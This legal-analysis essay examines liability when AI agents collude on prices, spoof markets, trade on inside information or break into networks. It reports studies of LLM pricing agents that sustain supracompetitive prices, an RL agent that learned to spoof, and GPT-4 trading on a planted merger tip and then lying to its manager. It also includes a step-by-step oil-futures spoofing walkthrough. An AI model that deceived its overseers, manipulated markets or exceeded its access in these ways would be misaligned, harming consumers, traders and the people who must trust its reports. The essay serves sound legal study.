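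On any single night, each hotel does better by charging the low rate, whatever its rival does. Both therefore charge low and earn 2 each, although they would earn 4 each if both charged high. If each instead charges high until the other cuts, and low from then on, a hotel that cuts earns 6 on the first night and 2 on every later night, which makes 10 over three nights. It would have earned 12 by keeping its rate high. The threat of retaliation is enough to keep both rates high without the hotels communicating.

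Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not prohibit rivals from keeping prices high without an agreement. Harrington quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that the statute "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". Communication between rivals can be illegal, but the high prices are lawful, and so is the strategy that sustains them. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, accepted that such pricing is undesirable but thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A judge can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. It is also hard for a judge to tell collusion from competition by looking at prices. If two petrol stations raise their prices on the same day, one may have accepted the other's invitation to collude, or the price of crude oil may have gone up.

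Harrington concludes that collusion by autonomous software is lawful for the same reasons. The hotel's ignorance has very little to do with this result. A manager who set the rates by hand, knew that a cut would start a price war and kept them high for that reason would not violate Section 1 either. The guests lose because nobody agreed to anything, and they would still lose if the manager had a plain-English description of the agent's strategy.

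### What the pricing experiments found

How much this gap matters depends on how often independent agents reach high prices. The modern evidence begins with Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who in 2020 simulated two firms selling similar but not identical products. Each firm used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation, usually picks the most profitable one and sometimes tries others. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price, to punish a rival that cut its price and then to return to the high price. Other researchers have disputed the interpretation, as Lee recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Some found that programs that experiment too little can reach high prices without any strategy of punishing price cuts.

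Unlike language models, Q-learning programs also need a long period of training, which limits their practical use. Sara Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes how the researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions also warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that a lower price can bring in more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions but were much higher with the warning, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose.

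Many of the agents' written plans included the goal of avoiding price wars. When Fish and colleagues rewound some of the simulations, inserted concerns about price wars into an agent's notes and ran the simulations again, prices rose. A repeat of the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave weaker results. With the cautious instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the exploratory instructions, 29% ended above the competitive price.

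These experiments matched identical agents, but real hotels may use different ones. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents one feature at a time. They used DeepSeek-R1 and told each agent its own price, sales and profit, but not how demand worked. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and a "short-sighted" one over a short period.

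| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
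| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences weakened collusion, and it hardly appeared with five sellers. But prices were higher with three sellers than with two. A difference in model size did not help customers either, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

Lee tested markets of four sellers, using the cheapest available models from four companies with their reasoning turned down as far as possible. Lee ran each combination of models twenty times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. Gemini sellers captured 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

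Lee's mixed markets as a group were no less collusive than the uniform ones, although the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than the average uniform market. This is in some tension with Keppo and colleagues' findings, but they varied the agents' assigned goals and what the agents could see, while Lee varied the company that made the model. In some of the mixed markets that Bichler and colleagues ran, one agent set a high price and the other repeatedly sold just below it, which kept both prices above cost.

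Lee also found that the seller that raised prices did not gain the most. Gemini set the highest opening prices, but in mixed markets DeepSeek and Claude sellers priced slightly below it and took a larger share of the profit. A rule that held only the price leader liable would miss the firms that profited most from its lead.

All of these markets are simplified, and Keppo and colleagues observe that firms adopted language-model pricing too recently to have produced much public data. The best field evidence concerns older software. Lee reports that where two German petrol stations were each other's only local competitor, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The likely effect for the hotel therefore depends on two things the manager doesn't control: how many competitors it has and which agents they use.

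The manager controls the agents' instructions, but instructions alone may not keep prices at the competitive level. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 experiments, a warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not eliminate pricing above that level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits worked better, and adding a competitor worked best.

### Tests that do not require an agreement

Courts made agreement the test for collusion partly because they cannot observe what a manager is thinking. Harrington argues that software can be inspected, and proposes banning certain pricing rules whether or not the firms have communicated. The obvious candidates are rules that reward high prices and punish price cuts. An investigator could read the code, or run the program on invented market data and see how it responds.

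Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that either inspecting a program's code or testing it would be reliable. The code of a neural network reveals little about what it will do. A test can cover only a tiny share of the situations a program may meet, and a firm could design its program to behave well when tested, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Language-model agents add a further difficulty because they produce each price afresh from their instructions, their notes and the recent history, whereas Harrington's software has a pricing rule that an investigator could isolate at any moment.

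Hartline and colleagues propose auditing the seller's price and sales records to measure its *calibrated regret*. For each price the seller charged, the auditor works out which price would have earned the most on the same occasions, with rivals' prices unchanged. The regret is the average profit the seller gave up by not charging those prices instead. In the two-hotel table, a hotel that charges the high price alongside its rival earns 4 a night and could have earned 6 by charging the low price, so its regret is 2. When both charge the low price, switching to the high one would reduce the hotel's profit from 2 to 1, so it has no regret. If a seller is really competing, its regret should shrink towards zero as it learns.

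This measure deliberately ignores the price war that a cut might have started. It therefore catches a seller that avoids cutting its price for fear of retaliation, as well as one that charges too much out of habit. It also allows for changes in demand. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district that charge more during the week. A hotel's high rates in a busy season would pass as long as a lower rate would not have earned more in that season. The manager would have to keep the right records and pass the audit, but would not have to understand the agent.

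The original audit required a seller to try every possible price occasionally, so that the auditor could estimate what each would have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. Where data are missing, its audit assumes the highest regret consistent with the records, and the seller passes if even that figure is low. The paper also shows why it would not be enough to compare the seller's profit only with that of the best single fixed price. One seller could lead another into charging high prices that benefit both, and both would pass this simpler test.

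A seller can pass an audit by behaving as though its costs were higher than they are. In simulations, some Q-learning sellers that charged high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor allowed for a wide range of possible costs. A regulator auditing hotels, for example, would therefore have to decide what it reasonably costs a hotel to let one more room for a night.

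Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for retaliation directly. They copy a running simulated market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compare its rival's next moves in the copy and the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and the test cuts one price to 1.63, a rival that drops to 1.63 has matched the cut in full. A firm with no wish to punish would still match roughly 30% to 45% of the cut, so Tran and Yu count a response as retaliation only if it is stronger than that and the cut was unprofitable.

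When one agent cut its price, the Q-learning programs in Calvano's market punished it by cutting theirs 1.3 times as much. Only one of nine language-model agents that worked from instructions alone punished price cuts. Most of the others that reached high prices seemed to follow fixed habits, such as anchoring on the size of the numbers they were given. Many wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one.

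The two audits would therefore often give different answers. An agent that charges too much out of habit has high regret but punishes nobody, so it would fail Hartline and colleagues' audit and pass Tran and Yu's. By Harrington's definition it is not colluding, although its customers pay just as much. Tran and Yu argue that the distinction should affect the remedy, since a cartel and an agent that misreads its market need different corrections. Their method would be hard to use on a working hotel, because the investigator would need copies of the neighbours' agents and commercial models do not reliably give the same answer to the same input. When the researchers ran two identical copies through OpenAI's service without forcing any price cut, the answers agreed in only 23% to 45% of calls.

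### California's AB 325

No US legislature has adopted any of these tests as a general rule for prices. California partly regulates the software itself through AB 325, which amends the state's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, and has been in force since January 2026. The law applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to recommend or influence a price.

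The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was already illegal. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person to adopt the recommended price, even without an agreement among competitors. The law does not define coercion. It also makes cases easier to start, because claimants under the Cartwright Act no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. They must still allege facts that make an agreement plausible.

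Hovenkamp believes that AB 325 would have changed the result in *Gibson*, had the claimants been able to use it. Whether it would have depends on how broadly courts interpret coercion. Cendyn's Las Vegas clients could refuse any recommendation, although staff needed permission to do so. The Atlantic City allegation that Cendyn scored hotels on their overrides comes closer to coercion, but even a poor score is mild pressure. Hovenkamp reports that a case has already been brought under the law over software that takes data from competing petrol stations and can send new prices straight to the pumps.

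The hotel with its own agent would probably not be liable in California. If it and a neighbour had bought the same product, their agents might count as a common pricing algorithm, since both rely on published rates. But the hotel coerced nobody, and the guests would still need facts that made an agreement plausible. If each hotel had built its own agent, their agents would probably not meet even that definition.

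## Securities law: intent to deceive when a trading agent devises the scheme

The hotel's guests lose their case because nobody made an agreement. Traders who lose money to the trading firm's agent do not need to prove an agreement, since one firm can manipulate a market by itself. But most US rules against manipulation require proof of the defendant's intent, and nobody at the firm intended to mislead the market.

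### Scienter, and the rules that do without it

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with buying or selling securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, enforces the section through its Rule 10b-5, and investors can sue under the same rule.

In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that investors suing for securities fraud must prove scienter, "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". The president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to invest in accounts that did not exist, and hid the fraud by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the brokerage's auditors, claiming only that careful auditors would have discovered the rule about the mail and asked why it existed,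 not that these auditors knew of the fraud. The Court rejected the claim because the statute's words, such as "manipulative" and "device", imply deliberate conduct. A trading firm that carelessly leaves its agent's order records unread is in much the same position as those auditors.

The Court left open whether recklessness could be enough, and most federal appeals courts have since accepted a serious form of it. A widely used definition, from the Seventh Circuit's 1977 *Sundstrand* decision, is much closer to knowledge than to carelessness. It requires an extreme departure from ordinary care and a danger of misleading investors that was either known to the defendant or "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it".

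Private claimants must also plead facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, which the Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Opacity helps the deployer because a judge may well believe the innocent explanation that the agent worked out the scheme by itself. Investors usually have to make their case about the defendant's state of mind before they have seen any documents, whereas the Third Circuit did not expect the Atlantic City guests to explain Cendyn's software at that stage.

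The SEC has an easier route under parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which do not require it to prove scienter, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). Section 17(a)(3), for instance, prohibits a course of business that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon the purchaser". The Court read this wording as concerning the effect on investors rather than the defendant's culpability, so negligence is enough. Rule 10b-5 contains a very similar phrase but still requires scienter, because the SEC cannot use a rule to prohibit more than Section 10(b) does.

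The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Its Rule 180.1 is mostly the same as Rule 10b-5 but expressly includes recklessness.

| Provision | Conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Fraud or manipulation in buying or selling securities | Scienter, which for most courts includes serious recklessness |
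| Section 9(a)(2), Securities Exchange Act | A series of trades that moves a security's price or makes trading in it look active | The purpose of getting others to buy or sell |
| Section 17(a)(1), Securities Act | A scheme to defraud in selling securities | Scienter |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3), Securities Act | Obtaining money through a false statement, or a course of business that works as a fraud on buyers | Negligence |
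| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Fraud or manipulation involving futures, swaps or commodities | Intent or recklessness |
| Anti-spoofing provision, Commodity Exchange Act | Placing orders that the trader means to cancel | Intent to cancel before execution |

### How spoofing works

Traders on an electronic exchange can see the order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. When offers to buy greatly outnumber offers to sell, many traders expect the price to rise and hurry to buy. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measured this reaction on Nasdaq in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023). Orders for immediate purchase of Apple shares arrived about every two seconds when offers to buy greatly outnumbered offers to sell, and about every seventeen seconds when offers to sell were more numerous.

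A spoofer exploits this reaction by placing orders it doesn't intend to fill. The Commodity Exchange Act, as quoted in Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017), defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before anyone accepts. Suppose the trading firm's agent deals in oil futures, each for 1,000 barrels, when oil costs about $80 a barrel.

| Step | What the agent does | How the market responds |
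|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers to sell 10 contracts at $80.03 | Nobody buys them, because other sellers are asking $80.01 |
| 2 | Bids for 300 contracts at $79.99, then raises the bid to $80.00 and $80.01 as the price climbs | Traders see heavy demand and push the price up |
| 3 | Sells its 10 contracts at $80.03 | The buyer expects the price to keep rising |
| 4 | Cancels the bid for 300 contracts | The apparent demand disappears |
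| 5 | Bids for 10 contracts at $80.00 and offers 300 for sale at $80.04, then at $80.03 and $80.02 | Traders see heavy supply and the price falls |
| 6 | Buys 10 contracts at $80.00 and cancels the offer of 300 | The apparent supply disappears |

The agent has sold 10,000 barrels at $80.03 and bought the same amount at $80.00, for a profit of $300 before fees. A fast program can do this in under a second and repeat it all day. The large orders stay just behind the best price, where everyone can see them but few people will trade against them.

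No single step is unlawful. The agent's orders are spoofing only if someone intended to cancel them from the start.

### How prosecutors proved intent in *Coscia*

Michael Coscia commissioned two programs that traded in much this way. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received a three-year prison sentence. The Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

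Much of the evidence came from the making of the programs. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified about the request for a decoy and also said, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017), that the purpose was to "pump" the market. The design was just as revealing. According to Quimbee's summary of the opinion, the software cancelled a large order after a short time, when someone accepted part of it, or when the small orders had traded in full. A genuine buyer of 300 contracts would be glad to get the first twenty, but Coscia's software cancelled the rest of the order after a partial sale. The trading records were consistent with this design. About 36% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded, compared with 0.08% of the large ones.

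Coscia argued that the definition of spoofing was too vague, because honest traders also program their orders to cancel. The court replied, in a passage the law firm Davis Polk quotes in *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, that a lawful order is cancelled only if some later condition arises, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to trade. One of Coscia's conditions for cancelling was the passage of time, which was certain to occur.

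If an agent learns the tactic by itself, its software may not contain a readable list of the conditions under which it cancels orders, but investigators could reconstruct one by running the agent in simulated markets and recording when it cancels. Those tests and the trading records might prove that the agent always cancels a large order as soon as someone starts to accept it. But the design of Coscia's programs was evidence of his intent because he had asked for that design, whereas nobody asked the trading firm's agent to work this way.

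A manager who reads the records, understands the pattern and leaves the agent running is in a worse position. A prosecutor could argue that this manager now intends the cancellations, since the firm keeps placing orders that the manager knows it will withdraw.

Knowing that a trading agent might spoof is probably not enough to make a firm liable for spoofing. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, cites CFTC guidance that "reckless trading, practices, or conduct will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation". The guidance made sense for human traders, who can hardly place an order intending to cancel it without noticing. But it may exempt a firm that knew its learning agent might spoof and used it anyway. The CFTC would then have to rely on Rule 180.1.

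### Agents that learned to manipulate prices

Byrd tested whether an agent could learn to spoof without anyone intending it to. He simulated an exchange with about a thousand traders. Half bid at random around a private estimate of value, and nearly all the others traded when the price departed from their own estimate. Ten fast traders tried to predict prices from the order book. Byrd then added a Q-learning agent whose only reward was its trading profit, less a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange. A separate program, trained on examples from a hand-written spoofer, scored each trader's orders from 0 (no sign of spoofing) to 1.

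| Trader under test | Average daily profit | Spoofing score | Average result for the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | $517 | 0.00 | –$1,654 |
| Learning agent that could only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.00 | –$1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.84 | –$158,853 |
| Learning agent that could also place and cancel waiting orders | $61,764 | 0.76 | –$756,587 |
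| The same agent, with less reward when the score was high | $19,987 | 0.07 | –$86,130 |
| The same agent, steered away from actions that would raise the score | $21,871 | 0.04 | –$83,964 |

(The last column leaves out the fastest of the ten, whose results Byrd reports separately.)

The agent found the tactic after only ten simulated days of training. The experiment's design helped, because Byrd had first checked that a hand-written spoofer could make money with the same set of actions. The order-book traders were also easy to exploit, since they followed a fixed strategy and did not learn that large orders could be misleading.

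Byrd concludes that the two agents in the last rows made good profits without learning to spoof, but the final column gives some reason for doubt. The order-book traders still lost nearly fifty times as much to these agents as to the one that could not cancel orders. The scoring program was trained on only one kind of spoofer, so the agents may have found a related tactic that it did not detect. Byrd accepts that the method can prevent only behaviour the program detects.

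Cartea and colleagues built a mathematical model of a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. Its algorithm can choose only ordinary orders, and none of its options is labelled as spoofing. The researchers worked out when the most profitable sequence of orders would still include a large misleading one, then checked those conditions against Nasdaq data for six large companies. All six met them, provided that the firm was willing enough to hold unsold shares. An algorithm with a strong enough aversion to holding shares would never learn to spoof. A deployer might therefore determine whether its agent spoofs by choosing a risk setting, even if it never considers spoofing.

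They also found a kind of spoofing that the US definition may not cover. In one case, illustrated with Amazon shares, the misleading order was worth placing only when the market maker would have preferred it to trade. A large bid made the market look full of buyers, so if the bid traded, the market maker could quickly sell the shares to traders the bid had attracted. A trader who hopes an order will trade can hardly be said to intend to cancel it first, but the order still misleads others. These results assume that the algorithm finds the best strategy, and nobody placed the orders in a real market.

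The July 2026 study by Tsaknaki and colleagues concerns another kind of manipulation. Its market had no order book, so the trading agent had no orders to cancel. After 500 practice rounds, the agent bought in each of the first 20 of its 21 trading steps and sold everything in the last. Two details weaken the result. When the researchers set volatility at a level estimated from Microsoft shares, no method, even one with full knowledge of how the market worked, earned a statistically significant profit. The agent succeeded when volatility was less than a fifth of that level. The reward formula also credited the agent with the value of whatever it bought at each step, and the rules required it to finish with no holdings, so it had a reason to buy early and sell at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign in the formula, the agent reversed the direction of its trades.

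US law would be hard to apply to such an agent even if the agent worked well in practice. Every trade was real and nobody made a false statement. In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), the Second Circuit held that ordinary trades can amount to manipulation if the trader has manipulative intent. Without that intent, the trades may be no different from any other large purchase and sale.

Courts are more familiar with false statements, and agents can learn to use those too. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a trading agent that controlled a language model posting on a simulated social network. The agent learned to manipulate another program that traded on the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%. Bathaee's hypothetical trading system with a Twitter account behaved similarly.

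All these results come from simulations or models, so they cannot show how often deployed agents manipulate real markets. They may still matter in court, because the *Sundstrand* definition of recklessness covers a danger so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. Each published experiment makes it easier to argue that the danger was this obvious to a firm that specialises in automated trading.

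### Insider trading

An insider's trades can look normal, because what makes them wrongful is the information behind them. No US statute defines insider trading in general terms. Manabat (2026) explains in *Artificial Insider* how the courts developed the prohibition from Rule 10b-5. Company insiders may not trade on important information that the public does not have. Outsiders may not either if doing so breaches a duty to the source of the information. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a lawyer breached such a duty by trading on his knowledge of a takeover that his firm's client was planning.

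Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, showed in 2023 that a language model could trade on inside information without being told to. It had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, manage a simulated share portfolio. A manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, the model searched for good trades without success, and a colleague predicted a general downturn. Another employee then told the model about a coming merger and warned that it was not allowed to trade on the news. In some runs the model traded anyway, usually acknowledging in its private reasoning that this was wrong. It then hid the reason for the trade from its manager, and sometimes repeated the lie when asked directly.

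In 2025, Anthropic tested sixteen models in the simulated businesses that the Law Commission describes. Manabat suggests that a model that leaks secrets to a competitor might create liability for tipping, which is passing inside information to someone who trades on it. This seems doubtful because, under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a tipper is liable only for disclosing the information for a personal benefit, and it is unclear what would count as a benefit to a model. Both sets of researchers had designed their scenarios to provoke misconduct, and even then it occurred inconsistently. Manabat knew of no real case in which an AI system had traded on inside information without its user's approval.

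*Artificial Insider* does not examine scienter, but the problem would arise under SEC Rule 10b5-1. Under that rule, a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they trade. A company has a defence if the individual who made the investment decision was not aware of the information and the company had reasonable procedures to prevent insider trading. In Apollo's scenario, the employee who passed on news of the merger knew about it but did not decide to trade. The model did, and it is not an individual. The company could argue that no human decision-maker knew about the merger, while the SEC could reply that the defence applies only when a human made the decision.

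Manabat recommends that financial firms adopt written policies under which a person approves every action an agent selects. That would return the decision to a person, but not necessarily an informed one. As Manabat notes, Apollo's researchers knew which trade to watch because they had planted the tip, whereas a supervisor at a real firm would not know that a tip existed. Approval would help only if the reviewer could see what the agent had read. A policy can also be used against the people it covers. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, a court relied partly on a company's broad insider-trading policy to find that an employee could have breached a duty by trading in a different company's shares.

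### How EU law defines manipulation

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation largely by its effects. Under Article 12, a person manipulates the market by placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or that is likely to hold the price at an artificial level. The part on trading signals does not mention intent. The article also mentions cancelled orders and algorithmic trading.

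A trader can avoid liability by showing a legitimate reason for the order, but only if the order also followed one of the very few market practices that the authorities have formally accepted. The rule on spreading false information is more lenient, because it covers only people who knew or ought to have known that the information was false. Liability for an agent's misleading posts would therefore depend on what its deployer knew or ought to have known, while liability for the agent's misleading orders would not.

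Criminal liability is narrower. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize market manipulation at least when it is serious and intentional. Under EU law, then, a deployer that knew nothing of its agent's tactic has a defense to the criminal charge, but a much weaker one against a regulator's fine, which for a company can reach 15% of annual turnover or more. The deployer's degree of responsibility can still reduce it.

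### Replacing scienter with a test of harm

Some US scholars also want the law to rely less on intent. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), law professor Gina-Gail Fletcher argued that the focus on scienter weakens deterrence, because algorithms cannot legally form intent and it is often almost impossible to prove the intent of the people behind them. A harm-based test would avoid both problems by asking whether the trading distorted prices or misled other traders, and how much they lost. The trading firm could not use the fact that nobody there understood the agent as a defense.

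The main objection is that honest cancellation can look like spoofing from the outside. In Cartea and colleagues' data, when the order book for Apple was balanced, traders posted new offers to buy about 770 shares every second, but immediate sales used up only about 18. Traders must have withdrawn nearly all the rest. A market maker constantly revises its prices as news arrives, and some of its abandoned orders will have misled somebody. If regulators punished it for that, it might post fewer offers or widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, at a cost to every investor. In Cartea and colleagues' model, a wider gap also makes spoofing more profitable.

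A single cancelled order proves very little, but a long trading record can be stronger evidence. Coscia's large orders almost never traded, and they repeatedly appeared on the opposite side of the market from small orders that did trade. Byrd's scoring program distinguished the hand-written spoofer from the simulated honest traders almost perfectly, using only the sequence of orders and cancellations and whether each was to buy or sell. That result may not carry over to real markets. Byrd cites an experiment in which one program learned to disguise its spoofing as market making while another learned to detect it. A harm-based test would probably have to rely on patterns across thousands of orders and let the firm offer an innocent explanation. If that explanation depended on the firm's aims, intent would again be at issue, but the firm would have the burden of proof.

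### The trading firm under each rule

If the firm's agent traded oil futures and nobody read its order records, the firm would probably not be liable for spoofing, because no person intended the cancellations. Under Rule 180.1, the CFTC would have to show recklessness, and leaving the records unread looks more like negligence. The CFTC would have a stronger case if the exchange had already written to the firm about the cancellations, or if the firm's engineers had seen the agent spoof in a simulation and released it without any check.

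Suppose the agent had used the same tactic on shares. Section 9(a)(2) would require a purpose that nobody had, and Rule 10b-5 would again require at least recklessness. But the SEC could try Section 17(a)(3), under which it would have to prove only that a reasonable firm would have checked the records. An afternoon's review would have revealed the pattern, so the claim would be plausible if a court accepted that the orders operated as a fraud even though nobody meant to deceive. The section protects only purchasers, so it would cover the trader who bought from the agent at an inflated price but not the one who sold to it after the false supply had pushed the price down. Because most courts do not let private investors sue under Section 17(a), the traders themselves would still need to prove scienter.

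An EU regulator could use the order records to bring its case on both halves of the scheme, without showing that anyone at the firm had read them.

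## Tort law: foreseeable harm in place of known conduct

If no contract term covers the accounts agent's break-in to the supplier's network, the supplier has to rely on tort law, which deals with civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. The main tort is negligence. The supplier would have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused a kind of harm it should have foreseen, but not that anyone there knew what the agent was doing. Negligence is therefore easier for an AI agent's victims to prove than a breach of most securities rules, but they must have suffered a kind of loss that negligence law covers, and the supplier may not have.

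### What a claimant in negligence has to prove

US state courts divide a negligence claim into five elements, as Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*.

| Element | General question | Question about the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the defendant have to take care to protect people like the claimant? | Does a firm whose agent can reach the internet owe care to the owners of other computers? |
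| Breach | Did the defendant take less care than a reasonable person would have? | Would a reasonable firm have blocked the agent from outside networks? |
| Factual causation | Would the harm have happened without the breach? | Would a block have kept the agent out? |
| Proximate cause, or scope of liability | Was the harm among the risks that made the conduct careless? | Is a break-in one of the dangers that a block is meant to prevent? |
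| Injury | Did the claimant suffer a harm that the law compensates? | What did the supplier lose? |

None of these questions is about what anyone at the company actually knew. Knowledge can still be evidence of breach, because a reasonable firm that had received a warning would take more care.

*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) sets out Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula for breach. A defendant is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the company could block its agent from outside networks for $2,000, and a break-in would cost the victim $500,000. The agent might break in by any of fifty methods, each with a probability of 0.02%. Together they make a break-in about 1% likely, so PL is about $5,000 and a reasonable company would pay for the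 block. The company could work this out without naming any of the methods.

The method could matter more to proximate cause. Under what Kowert calls "refocused breach", the harm that occurred must have been serious and likely enough, by itself, to require the precaution. If a court defined that harm by the method the agent used, the expected loss (PL) would be only $100 and the supplier would lose the case. The modern trend is towards an "array of risks" approach, under which the harm only has to be one of the risks that together made the conduct careless.

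In *Derdiarian v. Felix* (1980), a New York contractor had failed to secure a construction site. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into the site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling-hot liquid. The court let a jury decide whether the accident was foreseeable, even though nobody would have predicted that sequence, because a defendant can be liable without having anticipated exactly how the harm would happen.

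A deployer might also argue that the agent's own decision was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's answer to this kind of argument, which is that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot blame the tiger for the mauling. If the deployer should have blocked the agent because the agent might break into other networks, the deployer can hardly escape liability on the ground that the agent did so.

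### Three descriptions of one break-in

The company's lawyers will describe the break-in as narrowly as they can, and the supplier's lawyers will describe it broadly.

| What the company had to foresee | Would a reasonable company have foreseen it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would fail to find a file, exploit this weakness in this supplier's network and copy the file | Almost certainly not | Deployers of learning systems would almost never be liable, and the least predictable agents would carry the least legal risk |
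| The agent might enter someone else's computers without permission | Probably, if it could run software on the internet and similar agents had got round access controls | Liability would depend on the evidence about such agents and the precautions available |
| The agent might harm outsiders in some way | Yes, as with almost any business activity | Foreseeability would exclude nothing |

The middle description is closest to what most courts require. Abungu quotes a Connecticut ruling that the injury must be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". However, no rule sets how broadly to describe that risk, and a judge who preferred a narrower description could ask whether intrusions into business partners' networks in particular were foreseeable. Abungu notes that claims can still fail at this stage if the harm came through an unexpected chain of events. Because juries usually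 decide the point, two companies could get different results on the same facts.

Whether a break-in is foreseeable also changes over time. The hacking studies that Kolt cites are only modest evidence that an accounts agent would break in without being asked. A company whose own engineers had watched the agent get round access controls would find it much harder to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

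### Abungu's broader category

A case may end before a jury considers any of this, because judges decide whether the defendant owed a duty. In Arizona and Wisconsin they do so without considering foreseeability, and in Oregon they in effect presume it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case. Abungu imagines a hospital whose AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the error. A judge who examined the facts this closely when deciding duty might accept that argument and dismiss the claim.

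Abungu argues that a novel causal path should not excuse the developer. Developers choose complex models over more readable ones for their performance, and they choose to let a system find its own methods. Abungu considers it unfair for them to benefit in court from unpredictability they created. Abungu therefore argues that judges deciding whether a duty exists should treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment as foreseeable. An agent is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. The patient's family would still have to prove breach and causation.

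The argument about choice is weaker for language-model agents, because decision trees and rule-based systems, two of the transparent alternatives Abungu mentions, could not do most of what these agents do. Often the only real choice is between an opaque agent and no agent. It is fair to hold a firm responsible for that choice, but the deployer makes it as much as the developer does, and Abungu's proposal covers only developers. This gap matters little in the hospital example, because hospitals already owe their patients a duty of care.

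A category this broad also raises the worry that negligence will turn into strict liability, because if "some personal injury" is foreseeable whenever someone deploys an agent, foreseeability no longer shields anyone from liability. Abungu considers a related criticism by the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unreasonably burdensome and will not make people more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter to breach and proximate cause, and that developers could take general precautions such as using more transparent models.

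The first part of the reply is convincing only if juries use a narrower description than judges do. Even if they don't, a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable, which is still an important difference from strict liability. That difference would almost disappear if juries could also infer carelessness from the accident itself.

### When a malfunction is evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that in some cases a claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury with no other evidence of breach. The jury could then find the developer careless but would not have to. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

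A court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a chatbot confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he then kills her.

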